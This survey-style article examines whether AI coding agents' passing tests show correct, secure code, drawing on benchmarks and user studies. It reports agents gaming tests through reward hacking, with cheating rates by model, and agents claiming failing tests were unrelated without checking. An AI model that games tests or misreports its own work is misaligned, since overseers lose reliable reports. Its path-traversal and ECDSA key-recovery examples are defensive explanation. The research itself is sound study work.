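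When code passes the agent's tests but fails the hidden ones, the hidden tests could also be unfair, as one was for `get_annotation`. Wang, Wu and colleagues checked for unfair tests in the 239 most puzzling stages, where nothing had gone wrong earlier and the agent's tests touched every stated requirement and passed, but the code still failed the hidden tests. The first author took 60 of these stages and traced the first unmet expectation in each to its source. All 60 expectations were supported, with 34 stated outright in the specification, 12 that followed from it, and 14 that followed from the existing code. The agent used wrong logic or misread the specification in just over half of the 239 stages, and missed a case or finished only part of the work in about a quarter.

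The last two rows of the table show what happens when such a mistake goes unnoticed. After a faulty stage, the agents missed the error 95% of the time and went on to build and test new work on top of it. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 84% of first stages, completed only 49% of whole features.

The agents also tended to dismiss test failures. Of the 367 stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing, the agent blamed a problem that was unrelated to its change or older than it in 321. It had run the same test on the code it started from in only 23 of those 321, though this would have shown whether the failure was already there. Some of these explanations must have been right, since 45% of the stages that ended with failing tests passed the hidden tests. But when an agent reports that "the one failing test is unrelated to my change", it has probably not checked.

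### What agents do after their tests pass

If an agent's own tests are such weak evidence, letting the agent keep working after they pass might help. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied what this extra work achieves. They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight openly available models on SWE-bench Verified, then used hidden tests to grade the patch at each point in a run.

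One of these models, Qwen3.6-27B, ran an average of 18 more commands after its tests first passed. In runs with the simpler of two scaffolds (the software that lets a model run commands and edit files), these commands accounted for 42% of the cost. The model mostly ran more tests, wrote new ones and tidied up, and in 80–87% of cases it then submitted the patch it already had. Stopping as soon as the same patch had passed twice saved 23% of the cost and lowered the score by an estimated 1.0 point, though the loss could have been more than 2 points.

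The loss from stopping early is the share of runs that the rule stops, times the share of those in which the agent would have gone on to change its patch, times the net share of such changes that turn a failing patch into a passing one. For example, if a rule stops 80% of runs, the agent would have changed its patch in 10% of those, and every 100 changes repair 15 more patches than they break, then the loss is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.15, or 1.2 percentage points. With the other scaffold, Qwen3.6-27B changed its patch much more often after a pass, so the loss was larger. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped.

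The tests in the two studies differ slightly, since Yang and colleagues counted runs of a project's own test programs, which include tests written by its developers, but the findings are consistent. An agent that has misread the task can run more tests for an hour and make little progress, because it judges every result by the same misreading. A pass can be a reasonable sign that the agent has nothing more to contribute, even when it is weak evidence that the work is correct.

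### Can programmers check the tests instead?

One proposed solution is for the AI system to write both the code and the checks, and for a person to read only the checks, which are much shorter. This works only if people can tell a good check from a bad one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested this ability in 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers.

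Each participant saw ten short functions from HumanEval, each with a description of what it does and an AI-written assertion about its result. They had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion was also correct. Every function had one correct assertion and one incorrect one, and the researchers varied which one a participant saw.

Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have achieved by guessing. More experienced programmers did no better. Participants were equally confident in both cases, at around 4 out of 5. Because they accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions, a programmer's approval multiplied the odds that an assertion was correct by only about 1.5 (74% divided by 51%).

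The largest gap was on task 58, the function that returns the sorted unique elements two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion was:

```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `l1` and `l2` are the two lists and `ret` is the function's answer. The assertion builds its own answer by keeping each value in the first list that is also in the second list and appears once in `ret`. But if the first list contains such a value twice, the assertion keeps it twice. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion compares it with [1, 1] and rejects it. Only 10% of those who saw this assertion noticed that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct one approved it. On average, about 14 people judged each assertion, so the figures for a single function are rough, but the overall difference is well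 beyond chance.

AI systems usually explain their code in plain language, so the researchers also tested whether explanations help. Some participants saw an accurate comment beside the assertion, others saw one that was wrong, too strict or incomplete, and others saw none. Comments didn't help overall, even when they were accurate. Incomplete comments seemed to do harm, since participants who read them judged less accurately than those who read accurate ones and felt more confident than those who saw none.

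People took longer to catch a bad assertion (123 seconds on average) than to accept one (97 seconds), so some of the errors may come from settling too soon on something that looks plausible. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they judged assertions. Those who judged an assertion wrong usually worked through a concrete case in which it would fail, often to confirm a suspicion they already had, and a programmer without such a suspicion has less reason to look for a failing case.

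The experiment was harder than real life in one respect, because participants had to judge the assertions by eye, whereas a programmer at work could run them on a few inputs. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, and half were wrong by design. Newer models probably write fewer bad assertions, but the experiment measured how well people spot them, and there is little reason to think that a newer model's mistakes are easier to see. The assertions were also general rules about a function's result. A test with one input and one expected answer, such as "the tenth hire costs £10", is easier to judge, and the shop owner would see at once that this one is wrong if somebody put it to her in those words.

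### When passing becomes the goal

The mistakes so far have been ordinary errors and misunderstandings, but problems also arise when developers use tests as targets. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For coding agents, the score often depends on whether the tests pass. Users set a similar target when they ask an agent to keep working until every test passes. In both cases, the agent sometimes makes the tests pass without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

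How often agents cheat now depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the tracker covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each model tries every variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

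Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers agents that overstep a limit on what they may do, so these aren't rates of false passes. Gray Swan also wrote the scenarios to measure cheating, so the rates in everyday use may be quite different. The range does show that training on tests doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. With the best models, ordinary error seems to be a much bigger reason than cheating to doubt a pass. In the FeatureArc benchmark, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model from the same family as GPT-6.2 Astra, failed the hidden tests in about 45% of the stages where its own tests had passed.

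Training can also reward wrong programs when nobody has cheated. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different patches that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had written for SWE-Gym tasks and that passed the tests. They counted a patch as a false pass only if two AI systems judged it wrong and a script confirmed that it had broken something. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the reference solution, but a different output on the patch. By that rule, 26% of the patches were false passes and another 37% were uncertain. The rule leaves out incomplete fixes that break nothing, which makes the figure too low. But when two of the researchers examined 15 of the false passes, one agreed with 10 of the verdicts and the other with 12, which would bring the 26% down to about 20%.

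To see what such errors do, the researchers trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks. The training method compares eight attempts at each task and favours those that scored higher than the rest, so the model learns nothing when all eight pass or all eight fail. A narrow test does the most damage when only some attempts satisfy it. One task was to make pandas, a data analysis library, phase out input given directly as a string of JSON, a common data format. The issue didn't specify how to word the warning to users, but the hidden test required the developers' exact sentence. In one group, all eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that sentence passed. Four others failed only because their wording differed, so training favoured knowing the sentence over solving the problem.

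Removing or repairing tasks whose tests reject correct fixes made the training more effective. The resulting models scored 2.4 points higher on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on tasks from a newer version of SWE-bench Pro than models trained on the original tasks. Dropping the tasks that the small model never solved, a common shortcut, gave no such gain.

Adding tests to catch false passes had no clear effect. The new tests caught about a quarter of the false passes, but the model trained with these tests passed them only slightly more often than the model trained without them. The additions may have been too few to matter, and the study covers one small model with three training runs for each set of tasks. The SWE-bench scores couldn't have settled the question either, because the tests behind them also accept false passes. A model that had learned to write fewer false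 passes wouldn't necessarily have scored higher.

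## Is code that works also secure?

A program can give every user the right result and still let a stranger read private data or overwrite files. A fault that an attacker can use in this way is called a vulnerability. Ordinary functional tests are badly suited to finding vulnerabilities because they only check whether permitted inputs give the wanted results. A program is secure only if no input that an attacker can choose gives a forbidden result. Attackers search for such inputs deliberately, so their rarity gives little protection.

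In principle, a specification could list everything the program must never do, and an insecure program would then be incorrect. But people who ask for software usually describe what they want it to do, and they may not know what to forbid.

### An importer that handles every normal archive

Suppose the bicycle hire shop lets customers upload a ZIP archive of signed hire forms, and the tool unpacks it into a folder called `/shop/forms`. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, mention a document importer of this kind as an example of code that works and isn't safe. The central lines might be:

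```python
for name in archive.namelist():
    path = os.path.join("/shop/forms", name)
    with open(path, "wb") as file:
        file.write(archive.read(name))
```

For each file in the archive, the program adds the file's name to the folder's path, opens a file at that location and copies the contents into it. A form called `anna.pdf` goes to `/shop/forms/anna.pdf`. The owner can try a hundred archives and find every form in the right folder.

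But whoever makes the archive chooses the file names in it, and two dots in a location mean "go up one folder". If an attacker includes a file called `../website/index.html`, the location becomes `/shop/forms/../website/index.html`, which is the same as `/shop/website/index.html`. If the tool has permission to write there, it replaces the shop's home page with the attacker's file.

A safe importer works out where each file would end up before writing it, and refuses any file that would land outside the folder. That check has no effect on a normal archive, so the safe and unsafe versions behave identically on every upload the owner is likely to try.

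Even a test with a hostile input doesn't always distinguish secure code from insecure code. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two AI-written programs that both return nothing, without an error, when given a dangerous file path. A record of each program's steps shows that one rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and happened to fail.

### The Moltbook database

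Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became popular in January 2026. Its founder said he hadn't written a single line of its code. The site worked: agents could post, comment and vote. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Wiz's researchers gained full access to the site's database within minutes. They browsed like normal users and read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser.

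That code contained a key to the database, which Moltbook kept with a hosting service called Supabase. Supabase designed such keys to be public, provided that the site's owner sets rules about which rows each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to the whole database. The researchers could reach 1.5 million tokens for controlling agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other companies' services.

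Wiz reported the fault on the evening of 31 January, and the first fix came within an hour and a half. It stopped strangers from reading the main tables, but the researchers could still edit other people's posts. They then found more exposed tables, and the last fix came about three hours after the report. Wiz sells security products and benefits from such stories, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

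Using the site would not have revealed the problem. Access rules only prevent things, so nothing stops working when they are missing.

### Rebuilding code that was once vulnerable

The Last Secure Code Benchmark, published in October 2026, measures how often working code is insecure, using code that once contained a vulnerability. It covers 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Of these, 115 were already public, and security experts recreated the other 35 from faults in their own companies' Java software. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the code that had contained it and asked an AI agent to write that code again. They did this for three sizes of removed code, which makes 450 tasks.

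| Task size | What the agent writes | Average length of the removed code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function | Missing pieces of existing files | 155 lines |
| File | Whole files | 1,782 lines |
| Repository | A whole project or a large part of one | 4,120 lines |

The agent receives a specification of what the code must do, with no mention of security. It can build the program and write its own tests, but it has no internet access and never sees the two suites that grade its work. The functional suite has about 11 tests per task. The security suite has about 7, each of which attacks the running program and checks whether the attack succeeds. One task is to write a service that connects storage to a computer. Its security test hides an extra command in the name of a storage location and checks whether the computer runs it.

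The researchers checked both test suites on code they knew to be vulnerable or repaired. The functional suite had to pass on both versions, while the security suite had to fail on the vulnerable original and pass on the repair. An empty solution had to fail both suites. The researchers had rewritten the tests that came with the public vulnerabilities because many of those only searched the program's text for certain words, so adding a comment could satisfy them. To check that the new tests didn't share this weakness, they pasted the repair into the vulnerable code as comments, which don't affect how the program runs, and required the security suite to fail.

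Specifications can also be unfair if they give away the repair or push the agent towards the vulnerable design. Five security experts checked each specification for both problems. A second expert independently reviewed 30 of the tasks and agreed with the first more than 93% of the time.

Six models attempted every task once.

| Model | Passed the functional suite | Passed both suites | Insecure share of the working solutions |
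| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 82% |

About three in four solutions that passed the functional suite contained a vulnerability. The functional pass rate was also a poor guide to which model wrote safer code. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass rate and the least secure working code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more tasks than GLM-5.3, but their working solutions were insecure equally often.

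These figures may still overstate how secure the models' code is. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) explains that tests of this kind give only an upper limit on a program's security, since they can't try every malicious input.

### What made a secure solution more likely

The agents' code worked less often on larger tasks, but it wasn't generally less secure. The fairest comparison uses the 52 vulnerabilities for which all six models produced working code at every task size. On these, GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure solutions rose from 23% for function tasks to 42% for repository tasks. Three other models improved by less, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 27% to 25% and GLM-5.3 from 29% to 21%. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the surrounding code and reproduce the original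 design, including its fault, while an agent that builds a whole module chooses its own design.

Success at one size was also weak evidence of success at another. The best model avoided the same vulnerability at all three sizes in only 18 of the 150 cases.

Taking more turns (steps in which the agent acts and sees the result) didn't help much either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and wrote secure code for the most tasks. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many turns and wrote secure code for fewer tasks. The models differ in many other ways, but within most models, too, secure working solutions took about as many turns as insecure ones.

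An agent can test its code carefully and still miss a security flaw, as Kimi-K3 did in one attempt at writing an importer for archives of configuration files. It wrote its own tests, discovered that a damaged archive would count as a successful import, fixed this, and submitted the code once 33 checks passed. The code then passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but all four attacks on it succeeded. It read the files with a setting that lets them create any kind of program object on the server, so a hostile file could make the server write files or contact another computer. None of the 33 checks tried such a file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol chose the safe setting and passed both the functional and security tests.

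The type of vulnerability made the largest difference. The table shows six of the benchmark's eight groups, with the results of all six models combined.

| Type | What a secure program must do | Passed both suites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory safety | Stay within the memory set aside for its data | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | Keep files where they belong | 24.3% |
| Injection | Avoid running a user's data as commands | 23.9% |
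| Access control | Check who may do what | 18.3% |
| Server-side request forgery | Refuse to fetch forbidden addresses for a user | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Keep private data out of its output | 0.7% |

Good programmers often include memory checks out of habit. For example, if a list might be empty, they write the loop to stop when it is. The types at the bottom of the table depend on a policy that isn't in the specification, such as which data is private.

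In one of these tasks, the agents had to write a small part of syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The settings include a password, and the agents had to decide how the settings appear in syft's reports. All six models followed the neighbouring code, which includes every setting, so the password appeared in reports that users publish. The fix changes two labels, but it requires knowing that the value is secret and that other people will read the report.

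### Do warnings help?

The researchers repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6-Sol's share of tasks that passed both suites rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 improved by 16 and 17 points, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by only one. The functional pass rates barely changed. The sentence is well worth adding, but it made little difference to information exposure or request forgery. More than half of the tasks still failed at least one suite.

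Results were less encouraging on an earlier benchmark, SusVibes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first version December 2025) describes its 186 tasks, built from open-source Python projects in which a human programmer had written a vulnerable feature that somebody later repaired. The best system, Claude 4 Sonnet running in the agent software SWE-agent, produced working code for 57.0% of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure. The agents had already received a general reminder about security, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the newer benchmark's main results.

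One task was to write Django's function for checking passwords. When an account exists but has no usable password, the repaired version still does the work of a password check, so the reply takes about as long as it would for a name that doesn't exist. The agent's version returned immediately, and the quicker reply can reveal that the account exists, the same kind of leak as on the bicycle shop's sign-in page.

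The researchers then tried two stronger remedies. In the first, they gave the agent a list of known weakness types and had it pick the relevant ones before writing any code. In the second, they told it exactly which type to avoid.

| Instruction | Working solutions, out of 186 | Working and secure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General reminder | 106 | 22 |
| Agent picks the likely weaknesses | 93 | 27 |
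| Agent learns the actual weakness | 103 | 28 |

Both remedies increased the number of secure solutions by five or six but reduced the number of working ones. When the agent chose the weakness types itself, it picked about seven per task, and even in its best group of solutions it found only two thirds of the real ones. When it was told the actual weakness, it still left that weakness in most of its working code, so a lack of warning can't fully explain the problem. A newer model might gain more from the same advice.

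### Tests that reward only function

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents write safer code when they can run tests as they work. They asked 15 models to write four kinds of network program. In one condition, the agent received a functional specification and a small public test suite that contained no attacks, and it could repair its program until the tests passed.

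One of the programs reassembles messages that arrive in fragments. If two fragments cover the same position, different computers may rebuild different messages, and an attacker can use this to get data past a filter. The internet standard therefore requires the program to discard the whole message. Kimi-2.6 wrote three versions that sorted the fragments by position and joined them without checking for overlaps, although a note supplied with the task listed the rule. All three passed the full public suite, but 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear result succeeded. When the agent also received a full security specification, 2 of 27 succeeded.

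Kimi-2.6 was an extreme case. For the median model, no attack on the reassembly program succeeded, even without the full security specification. But Kimi-2.6's programs show how little the public tests could reveal about security, since a safe program would have had the same results.

Programs written with test feedback were also sometimes less secure. Attacks on MiniMax-2.5's web forwarding programs succeeded 25% of the time when the agent had no tests and 42% when it had them. The researchers think that repairing code to pass a test can introduce a weakness in the same place. But with four attacks on each of three programs, the increase is about two attacks and could easily be chance.

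The results for DNS, the system that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical address, apply to far more of the models. An attacker can try to send a forged answer before the real one arrives. One defence is to write the name in a random mix of capital and small letters, such as eXamPLe.cOm, and reject any answer that doesn't repeat it exactly. When the researchers asked which security checks such a program needs, 13 of 14 models mentioned this one. Yet none of the 42 programs the 14 models wrote included it, because the security specification the agents were given left it out. After the researchers added a paragraph requiring the check, the attack succeeded against 13 of 38 programs, down from all 42.

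### Is ordinary AI-written code less secure than human code?

The rates from the two vulnerability benchmarks don't apply to everyday code. Every task involves code that once had a vulnerability, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured large projects and faults that took more code to repair. A function that adds up hire charges has far less room for a vulnerability.

The benchmarks also don't show that AI systems write less secure code than people. The human code that the agents had to replace was vulnerable in every case, so it would have scored zero. A fair comparison would give the same specifications to other programmers, which neither benchmark did. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), a comparison of human and AI code, found that this gap is typical of security benchmarks.

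Tasks that don't come from past vulnerabilities can give much lower rates of insecure code. BaxBench tasks call for small web applications, which the benchmark then attacks. In one set of trials, *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that 65% to 75% of the working solutions resisted every attack without any reminder about security, and 83% to 86% did with written security requirements. But the samples were small, and the number of programs that both worked and resisted the attacks hardly changed.

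Studies of code in real projects disagree about whether AI makes it less secure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared changes that coding agents and people proposed to popular projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the code, appeared in 2.9% of the agents' changes and 4.6% of the human ones. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) matched AI-written code with older human code from the same projects. A scanner, a program that searches code for likely faults, raised 10.0 alerts per 1,000 lines of AI code and 13.6 for human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical.

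*SWE-chat* (2026), which records how developers work with coding agents, suggests the opposite. When an agent had written more than 99% of the code, a scanner found 0.47 new security problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of it. The study didn't match the tasks, so vibe coders may have been building riskier kinds of software. They may also check the code less, and those who can't program have no one to review it for them. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025), a study of the top 1,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that people there act as gatekeepers for AI-written changes, and that faults last longer when their review is shallow.

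Scanners are also an unreliable test of whether code is secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), human reviewers judged 61% of the AI-written programs secure against the weakness being checked. Semgrep's results matched the reviewers' judgments on 65% of the programs and CodeQL's on 61%. Labeling every program secure would also have matched 61%. The studies of real projects therefore give little reason to think that AI code is generally worse than human code, but they can't show that either is safe.

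Newer models produce fewer vulnerabilities, but still a significant number, according to Sun and colleagues. Their own experiments, from November 2026, include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The researchers gave agents 20 pairs of tasks from large C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same missing code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was less safe in one than in the other. Every model did worse when the similar code was less safe, and the share of secure solutions was 35 percentage points lower on average. When asked to look for bugs in their own vulnerable solutions, the agents identified the vulnerability about 70% of the time.

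## Do users of AI assistants write less secure code and feel surer of it?

When someone writes code with an AI assistant instead of leaving the whole job to an agent, the code's security also depends on what they ask for, check and keep. They may catch the assistant's mistakes, or trust it and accept mistakes they wouldn't have made alone. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, tested this with an early OpenAI model. Later papers often cite the experiment as evidence that people write less secure code with an assistant and that they feel more confident about it.

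### The experiment

The researchers recruited 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates and the rest graduate students and professionals. They randomly assigned 33 to work with the assistant and 14 to work without it, which let them watch more people use the tool. Both groups could search the web and had up to two hours. The assistant was a version of Codex, a language model trained on code. Its users typed a request or the beginning of a program into a panel and could copy the reply into their code.

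All the participants knew that the tasks involved security. They had also passed a short check that they could follow a loop in a program, so the experiment doesn't measure how non-programmers would do.

Two researchers graded each answer by hand on whether it worked and whether it was secure. They set six tasks but left one out of the analysis because its wording was too vague.

| Task | Language | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
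| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one directory only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

The result for C was mixed. Assistant users did slightly better on this measure, but some of them had solved an easier version of the task, with fewer chances to make mistakes. Assistant users were more likely to mishandle numbers too large for the memory set aside for them. The assistant often produced code in JavaScript or Go, and nobody copied its code directly into a C answer.

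The gap is wider among the answers that worked. Of the 77 working answers by assistant users, 18 were fully secure, compared with 19 of the 37 by people without the assistant (counts calculated from the published percentages).

### Answers that passed their authors' tests

Participant 1008 had been programming for 44 years but had never taken a security class. The task was to sign a message with ECDSA, a standard method in which the signer uses a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The assistant's code didn't run at first because it didn't load a library it needed. The participant used the error message to fix this, wrote some tests that passed, and submitted code that produced valid signatures but was insecure.

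The usual fault on this task was a poor source of random numbers, which came with the library the assistant had chosen. Each ECDSA signature needs a new secret number, k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, with

$$s = k^{-1}(z + rd) \bmod n$$

Here z comes from the message, d is the private key, and n is a fixed number that everybody knows. An attacker who sees the message and its signature lacks only k and d. If the attacker can guess k, rearranging the formula gives the private key:

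$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod n$$

The attacker can then sign anything in the owner's name. A signature made with a guessable k still passes the public check, so a test of whether signing works can't reveal the fault.

Experience and training didn't rule out this kind of mistake. Participant 1010, who had 48 years of experience and had taken a security class, submitted encryption code that left out the tag a recipient needs to detect tampering. The text still decrypted correctly. Participant 1045, a student with one year of experience, tested a C function that converted numbers correctly but reserved too little memory for the result, which the tests didn't reveal.

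In the directory task, a function had to open files in the directory `/safedir` and refuse all others. Participant 1004 asked the assistant for a function that opens files, then added that it shouldn't open any outside `/safedir`. The assistant's answer checked how the path began, roughly like this:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
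```

The participant accepted it. The table shows what this check does with four paths. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and any program that opens the link is redirected there.

| Path | Where it leads | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `/safedir/report.txt` | Inside | Opens, as it should |
| `/home/anna/diary.txt` | Outside | Refuses, as it should |
| `/safedir/../home/anna/diary.txt` | Outside | Opens Anna's diary |
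| `/safedir/notes`, a link to the diary | Outside | Opens Anna's diary |

Most people would test the top two rows, one permitted file and one forbidden file, and conclude that the restriction works. The third path uses the same trick as the attack on the bicycle shop's archive importer. The fix is the same, except that the program must also follow any links before it checks the location. About three quarters of the assistant users wrote code that ".." could defeat, and nearly nine in ten wrote code that a link could defeat. Those who got it right already knew the technique or found it on the web, and the researchers suspect that having an assistant made people less likely to search.

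### How strong are the statistics?

The statistical support for the claim in the paper's abstract that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" is weaker than the wording suggests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the assistant had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Across all five tasks, after adjusting for participants' experience, training and student status, p was 0.056. The best estimate is that the assistant cut the odds of a secure answer by almost half. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase.

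For individual tasks, the same kind of analysis gave p = 0.018 for encryption and 0.17 or more for the other four. Five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck alone, so Perry and colleagues used a standard correction that required the smallest of the five values to be below 0.01. None of the five differences was statistically significant after this correction.

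Several simpler comparisons do give p-values below 0.05. Assistant users were more likely to submit insecure encryption (p = 0.017), less likely to submit a secure signature (p = 0.039) and more likely to mishandle links (p = 0.019). These comparisons don't adjust for participants' backgrounds, and some involve very few people. For the signature task, one of 33 answers from assistant users was secure, compared with three of 14 from the other participants. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of about 0.07.

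The database result has a different problem, because the paper's text and results table disagree. A program is open to attack if it builds a database command by pasting in whatever its user typed. According to the text, 36% of assistant users made this mistake, compared with 7% of the others (p = 0.041). But in the table, the figure for the others is 21%, or three people instead of one. With three, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.3.

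The estimates suggest that people using the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks, and the examples show how this could happen. The experiment is therefore reasonable but not strong evidence of harm from that assistant on tasks of this kind.

### Were they more confident?

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. The group with the assistant gave higher average ratings on all five tasks. Among participants whose encryption was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 for assistant users and 2.0 for the others.

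People who gave insecure answers also trusted the assistant more. On the directory task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those who gave secure answers. On the signature task, the averages were 3.53 and 1.0.

Some of these averages are based on only one or two people. The grading table lists two insecure encryption answers in the group without the assistant, and only one assistant user produced a secure signature. The paper doesn't report significance tests for the ratings. The link between trust and insecure code also doesn't show that trust caused the faults, because people who know more about security may both trust the assistant less and write safer code. On the database task, people with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs, compared with 25% for those without it.

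The participants' behaviour fits misplaced trust. One said during the session, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now". Only 1% of the requests to the assistant mentioned security or safety, although all the participants knew the tasks were about security.

### A student experiment with a smaller effect

In *Lost at C* (2022), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found much less difference. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions in C for managing a shopping list. Half had an assistant, based on a smaller Codex model, that suggested the next few lines as they typed. Three of the researchers then spent 22 hours reading all the submissions together, and marked every security weakness.

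The researchers tested whether the assisted group was at most 10% worse, rather than whether the two groups differed. This method comes from medicine, where it is used to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable. For severe weaknesses per line of code, the data supported this limit among functions that compiled, meaning they could be turned into a runnable program (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed their tests, the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.06).

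Counting weaknesses per line favours people who write longer programs, and the assisted students wrote about 13% more code. Their code had 2.21 severe weaknesses per function, compared with 2.09 for the unassisted students. The difference was small by either measure. The assisted students wrote about 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of the weaknesses, so the assistant's suggestions were about as faulty as their own work.

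In both groups, passing the basic tests did not indicate that a function was secure. Functions that passed had an average of 2.24 severe weaknesses with the assistant and 2.14 without it, about the same as functions that merely compiled. One student accepted a suggested function that writes an item's description into a fixed amount of memory. It passed the basic tests, but it never checks the length of the item's name. A long enough name would overwrite adjacent memory, a fault attackers often exploit.

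The type of task probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. In C, the main danger is careless handling of memory, and the students made so many of these mistakes on their own that the assistant could hardly do worse. Perry's C task also showed no clear harm. Perry's Python and JavaScript tasks depended more on choosing a sound library and anticipating hostile input. Someone working on these without an assistant might come across a warning while searching the web. The tools also differed, since one assistant completed a few lines at a time and the other could supply a whole answer.

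### Newer assistants

The controlled studies of newer assistants have not replicated either of Perry's findings. In the largest, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 freelance and other developers to write part of a small website in Python, with user accounts and a list of links for each user. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. All participants knew to pay attention to security. The researchers checked the 138 working submissions for five weaknesses.

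| Weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stores passwords unsafely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Lets users' text alter database commands | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Lets users' text run as code in a visitor's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Lets another website act in a user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Fails to check its input properly | 83% | 90% | 78% |

On average, the submissions avoided 1.81 of the five weaknesses without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not significant, but they were in the opposite direction from Perry's. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between paid Gemini and no AI had a p-value of 0.065. For free Gemini, the 95% interval for the odds of avoiding a weakness runs from 12% lower to 93% higher than without AI. A drop in security as large as Perry's estimate therefore looks unlikely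 on this task.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their confidence in their general ability to develop secure software, and all three groups had similar scores. Perry instead measured confidence in a particular answer. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but people who reported security experience did not.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested both claims more directly in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*. They asked 44 professional developers to do two tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot (running on OpenAI's GPT-4o) and one without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The harder one was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox.

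All 44 connection programs worked, but none was fully secure, because none checked that the name on the server's certificate (its digital proof of identity) matched the server the program was supposed to reach. An attacker with a valid certificate for another address could therefore pose as the server. Running the program against the genuine server doesn't reveal this flaw, since the connection succeeds with or without the check.

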